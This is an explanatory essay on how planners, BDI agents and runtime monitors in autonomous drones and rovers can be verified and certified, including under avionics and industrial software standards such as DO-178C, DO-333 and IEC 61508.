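# Certifying plans that autonomous systems make during operation

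## Plans made during operation, and why they are hard to certify

An autonomous system makes its own decisions and acts on them without a human supervising it. Some autonomous aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles and robots also make new plans while they operate, usually because a part has failed or the surroundings differ from what the designers expected. Before such a machine may work near people, an independent body normally has to certify it, which means finding that it complies with the applicable rules. This finding rests on evidence that engineers gather before the machine enters service. A plan that the machine computes two years later, in the half minute after a failure, did not exist when the engineers gathered their evidence, and no inspector will see it before the machine acts on it.

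Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (2020), describe certification as more a legal assessment than a scientific one. Their January 2020 preprint of the same title lists three assumptions that current practice often makes: the set of possible hazards is finite, engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and the set stays the same for the life of the system. Where these assumptions hold, engineers can take the hazards one at a time, estimate each risk and show how the design reduces it. In the preprint, Fisher and colleagues object that nobody can predict every safety problem in a complex environment, and that a component which learns during operation also makes the system's own behaviour uncertain.

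Planning during operation causes problems even where the three assumptions hold, because the hazard may have been identified in advance even though the system's response to it was not.

### A drone that loses a motor

Suppose a drone with six rotors is photographing a factory chimney at the edge of a town when one of its motors fails. It can still fly, but it is less nimble, uses more energy, and has to land somewhere within a few minutes. Drones like this exist at least as prototypes. *Prototyping of a multirotor UAV for precision landing under rotor failures* (2024) describes a fault-tolerant vehicle with six rotors, one of which can be tilted by a servo. A plan is useful only while the drone can still be controlled. According to *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations in Complex Urban Environments* (2023), advanced control algorithms may still bring a drone down safely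 after it loses a rotor, but after a complete loss of control the chance of a successful emergency landing is close to zero and only equipment such as a parachute helps.

A *plan* is a sequence or structure of actions that should reach a goal from the present situation. The drone's plan could be to break off the inspection, fly to the gravel yard, look for people, descend, and stop the motors. The *planner* is the program that produces the plan, and the *executive* is the program that carries it out step by step and reacts when a step fails. If the camera picks up a lorry in the gravel yard, the executive halts the descent and calls the planner again.

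Real designs often split the work further. In the inspection rover described in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), one component picks the hottest spot on a map as the next goal, a planner computes obstacle-free routes to it, another component selects the shortest route, and an interface turns that route into hardware instructions. A separate battery monitor can interrupt this process and send the rover to recharge. The developers wrote 28 formal requirements for the rover, even though it only moves on a flat grid.

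Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, give the standard mathematical form of the planner's task. A planning problem is a triple *P* = (*D*, *s*₀, *g*), where *D* is the domain model, *s*₀ is the initial state and *g* is the goal. The domain model describes the available actions, including the conditions each requires and the effects it has. A plan π = ⟨*a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ solves the problem if carrying out its actions in order from *s*₀ produces a sequence of states whose last state satisfies *g*.

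All of that takes place inside the model. An example with invented numbers shows the danger. The drone has 30 watt-hours left and needs 4 of them for the descent. An empty field is 1.2 kilometres away, and a slightly less empty gravel yard is 0.5 kilometres away. With six motors the drone uses 20 watt-hours per kilometre, so it needs 24 + 4 = 28 watt-hours to reach the field and land. A planner with that figure in its domain model picks the field, and the plan is correct by the definition above. But with five motors the drone actually uses 35 watt-hours per kilometre, so the battery runs out after about 860 metres, over the houses. Landing in the gravel yard would have taken 21.5 watt-hours, which the battery could have supplied.

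The fault in this story lies in the *environment model*, not in the planner. The environment model is all the assumptions about the world that a planner, a proof or a check relies on. It includes the domain model and assumptions that may not be written in any file, such as that the wind stays moderate or that the map is up to date. Shrinah and Eder write that a mistake in the domain model can lead the planner to find no plan, a plan that fails in the real world, or a plan that executes perfectly but is dangerous.

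### How new the plan is

"New plan" covers cases that differ a good deal in how much a certifier can know beforehand.

The easiest case to certify is when the drone chooses a stored plan. The engineers wrote "return to the launch pad", "fly to the nearest listed site" and "descend on the spot" before the first flight, so a certifier can read and test all three. The remaining question is whether the program will choose the right one. That question is smaller but still matters, because "descend on the spot" is a good plan over a gravel yard but a terrible one over a motorway.

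The next kind of plan is one that the drone assembles from stored parts, or completes during flight by filling in blanks in a stored plan. A landing manoeuvre with 40 possible sites, 5 directions of approach and 3 speeds of descent has 600 variants, and a team could simulate all of them. If the drone can chain three such manoeuvres, there are more than 200 million combinations. The engineers then have to base their safety argument on the blanks and the connections between parts, because they can't check every finished plan. Safe2Ditch, an emergency landing system for small drones, seems to make plans of this kind. According to NASA's *Safe2Ditch Technology*, the system uses the drone's remaining control authority and battery life, along with knowledge of the local area, to select a landing place and steer to it without a pilot's help. During the approach, it uses machine vision to check that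 the place is clear.

The drone can also compute a plan from a model of its actions, without a template. Twelve actions allow about 62 billion different ten-step sequences. Most make no sense and the planner discards them, but nobody can say in advance which of the others it will produce, so a certifier has to learn about these plans indirectly.

These categories overlap. A planner that may only fly to listed sites along listed corridors amounts to filling in blanks, even if it runs a general-purpose program. Restricting a planner this way is one of the easier ways to make it certifiable, but it prevents the drone from using a suitable field that isn't on the list.

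### The reasoning cycle of a BDI agent

Many programs that choose among stored plans follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) scheme. Beliefs are stored statements about the world, desires are goals, and intentions are plans that the program has started but not finished. The plan library is the set of plans that the programmers wrote in advance.

AgentSpeak, an abstract language for such agents, gives a plan three parts. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) shows the general form: a goal, a list of guard conditions and a list of actions. In the scheme of *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) the trigger is a change of belief, with a plus sign for a belief that the agent adds and a minus sign for one that it removes. A plan for the drone could look like this:

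```
+motor_failed
   : clear(gravel_yard) & in_range(gravel_yard)
   <- stop_inspection; fly_to(gravel_yard); descend; stop_motors.
```

When the agent comes to believe that a motor has failed, and also believes that the gravel yard is clear and within range, it carries out these four actions in order. The agent repeats the following cycle many times during a flight.

1. *Perceive.* The program reads its sensors and messages. Motor four draws no current.
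2. *Update beliefs.* It adds `motor_failed` to the stored statements.
3. *Raise events.* The addition creates the event `+motor_failed`. Several events may be waiting, and the program selects one of them for this cycle.
4. *Find applicable plans.* It collects every plan in the library with that trigger, then keeps those whose guard conditions hold.
5. *Commit to one.* A selection function picks one of the applicable plans and adds it to the intentions.
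6. *Execute a step.* Another selection function picks one intention, and the program carries out the next action in it. Then the cycle starts again.

Textbooks and tools divide the cycle differently. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) summarises the version in Jason, a widely known interpreter for AgentSpeak, in four steps. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), the agent starts each cycle by dropping the goals it has already achieved, and a new belief can trigger a reaction inside a plan that is already running.

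Two details of the cycle matter for certification. First, Jason handles one event and executes one action per cycle, so the steps of several unfinished plans can alternate. If the inspection plan is still among the intentions when the landing plan joins them, "turn towards the chimney" may come between "fly to the gravel yard" and "descend". A team that examined each plan by itself would miss this. Second, *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (2011) sets out a semantics in which an agent that finds no applicable plan for an event turns to the intentions it already has. A drone with no plan for a motor failure might therefore carry on photographing the chimney on five motors. A careful programmer adds a catch-all plan for such events, which is then one of the most important things to examine.

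### Four ways of checking software

*Model checking* explores automatically every behaviour of a model, or sometimes of the program itself, to see whether a stated property always holds. Engineers write the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Cardoso et al. (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, checked this one on a simulated Mars rover:

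□(A_rover move_to_waypoint(A) → ◇ B_rover at(A))

The formula means "It is always the case that, if the rover executes the action of moving to waypoint A, then eventually the rover believes that it is at A." The box stands for "always", the diamond for "eventually", the letter A before "rover" for an action, and B for a belief. The property concerns only what the rover believes, so a rover with a faulty position sensor could satisfy it and be somewhere else. When a property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a step-by-step path from the start to the violation, which engineers find very useful for debugging. Model checking is limited because large programs produce more states than a computer can explore, and because the result is only as good as the model.

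*Theorem proving* replaces the exhaustive search with a mathematical proof that the system meets its requirement. A person constructs the proof, and a trusted program called a proof assistant checks each step. Proofs can cover infinite sets of cases, and after a change engineers can re-run an old proof and repair only the parts that break. But constructing proofs takes rare skill, and when a proof fails, the user gets no counterexample and has to work out whether the theorem is false or only the proof is flawed.

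*Testing* means running the software and watching what it does. It needs no model of the software, and industry relies on it more than on any formal method. However, it covers only a sample of possible situations. A thousand successful landings in simulation don't show that the next will succeed with a different combination of wind, battery charge and bystanders, and Fisher and colleagues note that the range of behaviours open to an autonomous agent can be vast. Testing also requires a complete program, so it finds mistakes late, when they are expensive to fix.

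*Runtime verification* uses a program called a runtime monitor to compare the system's actual run with a stated property, normally while the system operates. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) uses a monitor to check, among other things, that a simulated rover in a nuclear facility signals a warning whenever it finds a cut in a waste barrel. Cardoso et al. use monitors to check, during operation, the assumptions about the environment that they made at design time, which is closer to the drone's problem. A monitor that compared the drone's real energy use with the 20 watt-hours in the domain model would have raised an alarm within the first few hundred metres. However, an alarm comes too late for any property whose first violation is a catastrophe.

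Fisher and colleagues call runtime verification the only formal technique that can run during deployment. That claim seems slightly too strong, since a program on board can also check a finished plan before the executive starts to carry it out. Their broader conclusion, that no single method is enough, is hard to dispute. Cardoso et al. needed a model checker for the rover's decision-making agent, a program verifier for the agent's interface to its environment, a third formalism for the library of actions, and runtime monitors.

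### Reactions, rules and principles

Which method fits depends on the kind of decision. Fisher and colleagues sort the decisions of an autonomous system into three layers.

The reactions layer consists of fast feedback control, such as an autopilot or the part of the drone's software that keeps it level on five rotors. The rules layer applies explicit, symbolic descriptions of required behaviour, such as staying below a given height, keeping away from people and not crossing the geofence (a boundary, stored in the software, around a forbidden area). In 2020, Fisher and colleagues knew of no industrial system that worked at this layer. They gave the imaginary example of an autopilot that reasons from a machine-readable version of the rules of the air. The principles layer holds abstract principles ranked by priority, such as the principle that human lives matter more than the aircraft. Only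 human pilots had shown the ability to apply such principles, which aviators call airmanship.

People write rules for normal operation, so unusual events fall to the principles layer. After a motor failure, every action available to the drone may break some rule. Fisher and colleagues describe such a case, in which an unmanned aircraft is going to crash and can either stay inside its geofence and come down among people or cross the boundary into an unpopulated area. A competent remote operator would tell air traffic control that the aircraft will violate the geofence, then let it cross. Software that treats the geofence as absolute would follow its rules and make the worse choice, crashing the aircraft among people.

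So the designer has to decide when the software may break a rule, how it can recognise those situations, and what it should do then. The law doesn't always allow exceptions. Fisher and colleagues mention that in Germany, when they wrote, a driver could not exceed the speed limit even to save a life. The argument was that saving one person does not justify endangering another. A regulator who took that view of geofences would reject the drone's best plan.

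A motor failure is about the most foreseeable thing that can happen to a drone, and a good designer can partly provide for it in the rules layer. Fisher and colleagues suggest ranking outcomes by severity, so that a crash into a heap of rubbish counts as better than a crash into the parked car beside it, and harm to a person counts as worse than any outcome without such harm. A certifier can read the written ranking and dispute it before the first flight. To apply the ranking, however, the drone must be able to tell people from gravel. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) reports landing success rates above 90 per cent in difficult real scenes with a system that judges the ground by camera. That is an impressive engineering result, but nearly one landing in ten could still fail, and a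 ranking of outcomes cannot correct the camera's misreading of a scene.

Human pilots also make plans that regulators have not examined, and regulators accept this because they examine the pilot. Fisher and colleagues propose using the pilot's licence as a guide. They would list the abilities it assesses, then work out how to assess the same abilities in software. The difficulty is that the licence leaves out abilities that examiners take for granted in people. For example, a human pilot would notice the loss of a wing and would not consider a manoeuvre that needs both. Software lacks this common sense unless an engineer has anticipated the loss of a wing.

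### What the evidence can be about

If nobody can examine the plan before the flight, the evidence has to be about something other than the plan, or the plan has to be examined on board. There are four options, which designers can combine.

Evidence about *the planner* looks the most attractive because a proof that it only ever produces acceptable plans would cover every plan, but such a proof is very hard to obtain. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) reported that nobody had yet fully verified a mainstream planner. Planners are complicated programs that developers tune for speed, and formal work had shown that even well-understood planning algorithms can produce incorrect plans. Even a perfect planner would inherit the errors of its domain model, so the model needs its own evidence.

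Shrinah and Eder show how that evidence can mislead, using a model of a microwave oven that should never enter an error state. A model checker finds a violation at once, by starting the oven with the door open. But a planner with the goal of heating food would never return that sequence, because it doesn't heat anything, and the plan it would return (close the door, start the oven) is free of errors. An engineer who tries to fix the false alarm may forbid useful behaviour. Shrinah and Eder therefore restrict the model checker's search to action sequences that violate the safety property *p* and also reach the goal *g*. In temporal logic, the model checker tests ¬(F¬*p* ∧ F*g*), where F means "eventually", and the model stops as soon as it reaches the goal. This removes the false alarms, but each check covers only one initial state and one goal. Nobody knows beforehand what state a drone will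 be in when an emergency starts, so engineers would have to repeat the check over a great many positions, battery levels and faults.

Engineers can prove some facts about all plans at once by proving them about the language in which the planner or the programmers write plans, and about the executive that interprets it. For example, if the language has no unbounded loops and every action in it has a time limit, then every plan in that language ends, including plans that nobody has written yet. But each restriction also rules out some useful plans, and expressive agent languages such as AgentSpeak exist because designers wanted agents that cope with the unexpected. Every designer in this field must therefore choose how much expressiveness to give up for how much proof.

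Engineers can instead gather evidence about *each plan* during operation, using a plan validator that checks whether the plan is executable and reaches its goal. Checking a plan is usually far easier than finding one, so the validator can be a small program that engineers have a realistic chance of verifying completely. But like the planner, the validator relies on a model, so one that used the six-motor energy figure would have approved the flight to the distant field. Validation also takes time, which a falling drone may not have, and someone must decide beforehand what happens if the validator rejects the plan.

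The remaining candidate is *the guard* around the plans. In this arrangement, known as run-time assurance, a trusted monitor tracks the drone's behaviour and switches to a simple, previously verified fallback when the drone nears a limit. The certifier examines the monitor and the fallback and largely ignores the planner, which can be as complex and opaque as its designers like. Safety then depends on the monitor switching early enough for the fallback to work from where the drone is. In the chimney example, the fallback has to work with five motors, although the engineers verified it with six.

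## What certification standards ask of software that plans

A certifier will compare any evidence the engineers gather with a standard, a document in which a panel of experts sets out how to show compliance with the regulations. The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, accepts it as one way to show compliance but lets applicants propose another. Small inspection drones often fly under a permit for a particular operation, so DO-178C may never apply to them. This section therefore assumes that the drone at the chimney is large enough to need a full certificate.

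DO-178C does not forbid planning, and regulators have already approved flight management computers that calculate climb and descent profiles in the air. But the standard assumes that engineers write down what the program should do and then write code that does it, so that a reviewer can compare the two. This is a problem for planners because their code only describes how to search for a plan.

### How much rigour, and who decides

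Engineers first assess the safety of the whole aircraft, including what would happen if each piece of software failed. The worst outcome determines that software's assurance level. The level sets how many of the standard's objectives the team must meet, and how many of those require someone other than the author to check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With an independent checker | Structural coverage |
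|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, crew barely able to cope | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, slightly more work | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

A planner that picks landing sites over a town belongs at level A unless something else on the aircraft would catch a bad plan. If an independent monitor would catch it, the engineers can argue for a lower level for the planner and apply the more rigorous assurance to the monitor. This is much of the appeal of run-time assurance, and it explains why few people try to certify a general planner to level A.

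### Tracing a requirement to code

DO-178C requires a documented trace, in both directions, between each requirement, the source code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose an aircraft that has lost a motor must not cross a busy road below 30 metres. In a conventional program, a reviewer can point to the lines that compare the height with 30. A planner's search code has no such lines, and instead tries actions in various orders and tests whether the result satisfies the goal. Whether the aircraft stays high enough over the road depends on what somebody wrote in the domain model.

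The search code can be traced to a requirement such as "return a sequence of actions that reaches the goal according to the model, or report failure", and a team could verify that the code meets it. But the behaviour that the certifier cares about is now defined in data instead of code.

DO-178C treats data of this sort as a *parameter data item*, a file that influences what the program does without changing the program, such as a configuration file. Engineers must either verify the file together with the program or test the program over every value that the file could hold. A domain model seems to be a parameter data item, and so does a library of AgentSpeak plans. Since nobody can test a planner against every possible domain model, the team has to verify the planner with the specific model it uses, and reconsider that evidence whenever either changes. A plan library has an advantage over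 a domain model here, because engineers can trace each stored plan to its own requirements. For example, the plan for a motor failure traces to the requirements about motor failures, and a reviewer can read it.

The standard also calls for confidence that the program has no unintended functions. This requirement is hard to interpret for a planner, whose purpose is to produce plans that its designers hadn't thought of.

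### Coverage that reaches 100 per cent too soon

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, every statement must have run. At level B, every decision must also have come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition inside a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own.

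A hand-written line of code might let the drone land if the site is clear, within range and dry. These three conditions have eight combinations, but the level A measure needs only four tests: one with all three conditions true, and one for each condition with only that condition false. If the team forgot to test a wet site, the coverage report would show that the case was missing.

In an agent program, the same three conditions form the guard of a stored plan, which the interpreter treats as data. One general routine in the interpreter looks up each belief in a guard and stops at the first that fails. A few tests exercise every branch of that routine, and coverage of the interpreter then stays at 100 per cent however many plans the library contains, even if nobody has tested them. Coverage of a planner's search loop has the same weakness, since a few toy problems might exercise the whole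 loop.

Engineers could instead define coverage over the plan library, requiring tests that make the agent select every plan and that show each guard condition determining whether a plan is selected. They would have to negotiate this measure with the regulator, because DO-178C doesn't define one for agent plans. The measure also wouldn't cover the different orders in which steps can run when Jason's reasoning cycle switches between unfinished plans. The steps of two four-step plans can interleave in 70 ways, and those of three such plans in 34,650.

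### Memory and time

Reviewers working to DO-178C check how much memory the code needs and how long it can take in the worst case. A flight control loop with a 10-millisecond deadline must meet it every time.

According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, efficient general-purpose planning with expressive actions is known to be impossible. An exhaustive search through the drone's 62 billion ten-step sequences would take about 17 hours at a million sequences a second. A good planner uses rules of thumb and typically needs a tiny fraction of that time, but the certifier wants to know the worst case. Using less memory can also make the search slower. A search that follows one sequence at a time only has to remember ten steps, but it wastes time revisiting the same situations. A search that remembers every situation it has seen is faster, but it can run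 out of memory.

The obvious remedy is to give the planner a fixed block of memory and two seconds, and to stop it when either runs out. This makes the limits on memory and time easy to establish, but it changes the requirement to "return a plan within two seconds or report failure". The team has to show that the aircraft is safe when the planner reports failure, and it will struggle to estimate how often that will happen, because some starting positions are far harder to plan from than others.

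Agent interpreters bring a different problem, which is unpredictable memory use. Jason runs on Java, and Java programs normally create objects as they run and rely on a garbage collector to recover the memory at times the programmer doesn't choose. The agent's beliefs can also accumulate during a long flight. DO-332, the supplement to DO-178C on object-oriented software, permits dynamic memory management, but the team must show, among other things, that memory can't run out or become too fragmented to use, and that each request for memory finishes within a known time. A team writing a small interpreter from scratch could probably meet those conditions, but it would be much harder to show that an existing research interpreter meets them.

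### Proof in place of some tests

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, suits planners better than the rest of the standard. It allows engineers to submit a mathematical analysis as evidence in place of reviews or tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might not, and the engineers must justify every assumption. They must still do some testing on the real hardware, because a proof about source code doesn't by itself cover the compiler or the processor.

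When a proof replaces tests, there may be no test runs from which to measure structural coverage, so DO-333 requires other checks instead. The team has to show that the analysis fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the software contains no unintended data flows and no code without a purpose.

A proof can establish that every plan the program returns is executable according to its model, which a test campaign cannot do. Hill and colleagues found that nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner, which is a reason to expect hard work but doesn't show that verification is impossible in principle. The proof would also depend on the domain model being accurate. Under DO-333 that model is one of the assumptions, so the team must justify its figure of 20 watt-hours per kilometre, including for a flight on five motors. It also isn't clear what a complete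 set of requirements would be for a program whose job is to handle unexpected situations.

DO-178C governs whether software meets its requirements, so a team could satisfy it by giving a planner modest requirements and meeting all of them. The safety assessment of the whole aircraft covers whether those requirements are enough to keep people safe, which is the harder question for an on-board planner.

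### "Not recommended"

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, covers electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 up to 4. Its third part, on software, has a table that marks techniques as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended at each level. The European railway standard EN 50128 uses the same kind of table and adds a level 0. Both tables have entries for artificial intelligence that corrects faults and for dynamic reconfiguration.

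| Technique | Standard | SIL 0 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for fault correction | IEC 61508-3 (2010) | no such level | neutral | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | IEC 61508-3 (2010) | no such level | neutral | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |
| AI for fault correction | EN 50128 (2011) | neutral | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |
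| Dynamic reconfiguration | EN 50128 (2011) | neutral | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |

In 2023, EN 50716 replaced both EN 50128 and EN 50657, the standard for software on board trains. A railway engineer starting a project now has to work from the tables in EN 50716. The railway rows above therefore show the position the industry held for over a decade, and may not match the current wording.

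Part 7 of IEC 61508 describes these techniques in terms that are more relevant to planning than the words "artificial intelligence" would suggest today. The entry on fault correction covers programs that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance, using rules that engineers can derive from the specification. This describes an expert system from the 1980s, but it also fits a BDI agent that reacts to a failed motor. Dynamic reconfiguration means moving the system's functions onto whatever resources still work after a fault. An agent that switches to a flight controller designed for five motors does roughly this.

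A team can use a technique that IEC 61508 marks "not recommended" if it writes down its reasons during safety planning and agrees them with the assessor. The table's entries apply only to software that carries out a safety function. If the planner only chooses where to take photographs, and a separate simple system keeps the aircraft away from people, the table applies to that system and not to the planner.

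In a neighbouring entry, IEC 61508-3 highly recommends *graceful degradation* at SIL 3 and 4. This means dropping the less important functions after a failure so that the vital ones survive. Engineers decide the order of importance in advance. The standard therefore favours a drone that responds to a failure by following a fixed list (stop filming, shed the camera, descend) and discourages one that works out its own response. The tables give no reason, but presumably the committee wanted an assessor to be able to read the response beforehand.

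### Why the standards like small languages

IEC 61508-3 also highly recommends using only a subset of a programming language at SIL 3 and 4. The best-known subset of C is MISRA C, which began in the British motor industry. For Ada it is SPARK, which has its own proof tools.

MISRA C forbids functions that call themselves, directly or through other functions. It also forbids allocating memory dynamically during operation, as C programs usually do with `malloc`. Both rules are "required", so a team can break them only with a documented justification. The rules make it possible to calculate by hand the most memory a program can need. Suppose the main program needs 200 bytes of stack and calls a site selector that needs 600, which calls a distance function that needs 150. If no other chain of calls needs more, the program never uses more than 950 bytes of stack. If the site selector could call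 itself, nobody could calculate that maximum without first proving how deep the calls can go.

SPARK restricts the language so that tools can prove properties of a program. One of its central rules forbids *aliasing*, in which two names refer to the same piece of memory and the program changes it through one of them. Suppose a procedure sets `reserve` to 4 and then `remaining` to 30. If both names could refer to one variable, `reserve` might now be 30, and a proof tool would have to account for that possibility at every assignment in the program. Without aliasing, the tool can rely on `reserve` staying the same when `remaining` changes. SPARK also keeps side effects out of expressions, so the order in which the computer evaluates the parts of a formula can't affect the result. With rules like these, the tools can prove that a program never divides by zero, overflows a number or reads past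 the end of an array, for all inputs. DO-333 allows such a proof to be used as certification evidence.

Early versions of SPARK also excluded recursion and pointers. Newer versions allow pointers under an ownership rule, which lets only one name at a time change the data. They also let programmers prove that a recursive function terminates by declaring a quantity that shrinks with each call. The subset grew as the proof methods improved. This is mildly encouraging for designers of agent languages, because a feature that is too hard to certify today may become certifiable later.

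A planner can be written in either language subset, using a fixed array to store the situations it has already examined and a loop instead of the usual textbook recursion. This makes the program predictable, but its plans can still be wrong if the domain model contains an incorrect energy figure. Similar guarantees about the plans would require restricting the language they are written in.

### New rules for artificial intelligence in aviation

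Aviation bodies have been working for some years on rules for software that DO-178C fits badly, starting with machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns from the American engineering society SAE International, sets out what a new standard would need to allow machine-learned components in safety-critical airborne and ground systems.

The resulting standard has two numbers, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, because a joint committee is writing it. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) described its subject as systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning" and aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page at EUROCAE listed the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) used a broader title, about products "Implementing AI",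 but the draft's own title refers only to machine learning. A planner that searches a hand-written model has no training data, so it lacks most of what such a standard would examine.

A symbolic planner returns the same plan for the same input every time if it has a fixed rule for breaking ties and a limit on the number of search steps. The working group's page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that other avionics software lacks, which does not fit such a planner well. The planner is hard to certify because of the number of possible inputs and plans.

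The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards covering symbolic methods. Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, was titled as guidance for "Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications". At level 1 the software assists a person, and at level 2 it acts under a person's oversight. Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). It also extends the guidance to level 3, "advanced automation", where the person may be remote or absent. Comments were due by 12 August 2026.

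Issue 03 is draft guidance, and EASA's formal rulemaking is narrower. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the notice covers data-driven AI at levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each branch of aviation. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal and Issue 03 among its recent work but did not mention a second proposal. An aircraft that plans its own emergency landing by symbolic search therefore seems to fall outside the proposed rules on two grounds, its technique and its level of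 autonomy.

How Issue 03 would treat a planner depends on how it defines symbolic AI. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, reports that EASA distinguishes a traditional program, in which people wrote every rule and can trace it, from a system whose reasoning engine draws its own inferences from a knowledge base. If that is right, a planner with a domain model is symbolic AI. A BDI agent that chooses among stored plans is a borderline case, and its designers would have some reason to argue that it's an ordinary program. The summary also reports that EASA would shift part of the burden of proof from the code to the correctness and completeness of the knowledge base, and would accept a precise statement of the system's operating conditions in place of the missing trace from requirement to code. Both changes would help with the traceability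 problem. They would also make the domain model the main item examined in certification, which seems right.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from 2024, sets out principles and directions for future work, but an applicant can't certify anything against it. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) counts it among fragmented and exploratory initiatives. The roadmap mainly distinguishes between systems that finished learning before installation and systems that go on learning in service. A symbolic planner doesn't learn at either stage, so the distinction gives its designers little guidance.

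### Examining the software as if it were a pilot

If no standard supplies suitable requirements for a planner, they have to come from elsewhere. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* proposes starting from the pilot's licence to find them. The procedure also covers the controls that the machine presents to its operator.

To get a licence, pilots must show that they can read notices about temporary changes, such as a closed runway. A written examination works for people because they can't memorise every answer and have to reason their way to some. Software could store every answer and still be unable to use any of them, so examiners would have to put it in situations where the knowledge matters, or prove that it always acts on that knowledge. For the drone, they might issue a notice that closes the gravel yard and see whether the landing plan changes.

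The abilities that examiners take for granted are harder to list. A pilot knows without being taught that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and may recognise a bad noise the first time they hear it. After an engine exploded on one aircraft, the crew faced many seemingly unrelated warnings, but the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Some human traits, such as temper, do not need to be assessed in software. Other requirements depend on the task, so an autopilot that works only at cruising height does not need to be tested on landing.

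*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* adds that requirements must specify how busy the system will be. Otherwise, an automatic air traffic controller could prevent conflicts in the sky by grounding every aircraft. Similarly, a planner could satisfy the "plan or report failure" requirement by reporting failure every time.

There are good objections to using the pilot's licence as a model. An examiner who watches a candidate land four times infers that the candidate can land in general, because nearly everyone who can make those four landings can. Examiners have no such knowledge about a new planner, which may handle four sites well and fail on a fifth that looks the same to a person. Aviation also holds machines to a limit that no human pilot has to meet. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) cites a typical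 limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this limit, by flying alone, would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. A regulator would have to decide whether software that replaces a pilot should meet the pilot's standard or the machine's.

Regulators write rules for human readers, so the rules must be translated into formal specifications before they can be used in a proof. The framework article describes writing formal specifications as the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. ARSENAL, a program that translates English requirements into formal models, has known difficulties with the different ways of expressing a negative, and aviation rules contain many negatives.

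The licence is therefore a sensible place to look for high-level requirements, but it does not make it easier to trace those requirements down to code and tests, as DO-178C requires.

### A system that checks its own certificate

A certificate describes the system as it was on a certain day, but batteries age and sensors drift. Fisher and colleagues (2018) propose that the system should check during operation whether it is still within the bounds under which the regulator certified it. They call this self-certification, though the system doesn't renew its own certificate. If it detects that it has left the certified bounds, or is about to, it takes some action to stop matters getting worse.

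In one design, a BDI-style agent consults four models. The *safety model* holds the limits and assumptions from the original safety case, and the *self model* describes the system's parts and how each should behave. The *task model* holds the goals and schedules, and the *interaction model* holds the system's obligations to its human users. If the self model specifies 20 readings a second from a sensor and only 10 arrive, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty and rely on others. Wrong readings at the right rate are harder to catch, and the agent might detect them only if the self model also describes plausible data.

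Their worked example is an unmanned aircraft that must report its status to the ground at least once a second:

□◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The self model contains a definition of a working antenna:

working(antenna) ⇔ (send(*x*, user) ∧ receive(*y*, user))

The antenna works if and only if the aircraft can send to and receive from the user. When the health monitor reports damage, the agent believes that the antenna isn't working. A safety monitor then infers that the aircraft cannot send, concludes that the reporting rule is broken, and alerts the agent. The agent looks for another way to meet the rule, reconfigures the software if that would help, or in the worst case makes an emergency landing.

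The monitor's inference is faulty. The definition and a broken antenna imply only that the aircraft can't both send and receive, and it may still be able to send. Fisher and colleagues then allow for this when they suggest that the agent may find that only reception has failed and carry on. But the monitor as they describe it would already have raised a false alarm about a safety-critical failure. This is a small slip in an illustration with two formulas, but a real self model would have thousands, and the safety of the scheme depends on their being right.

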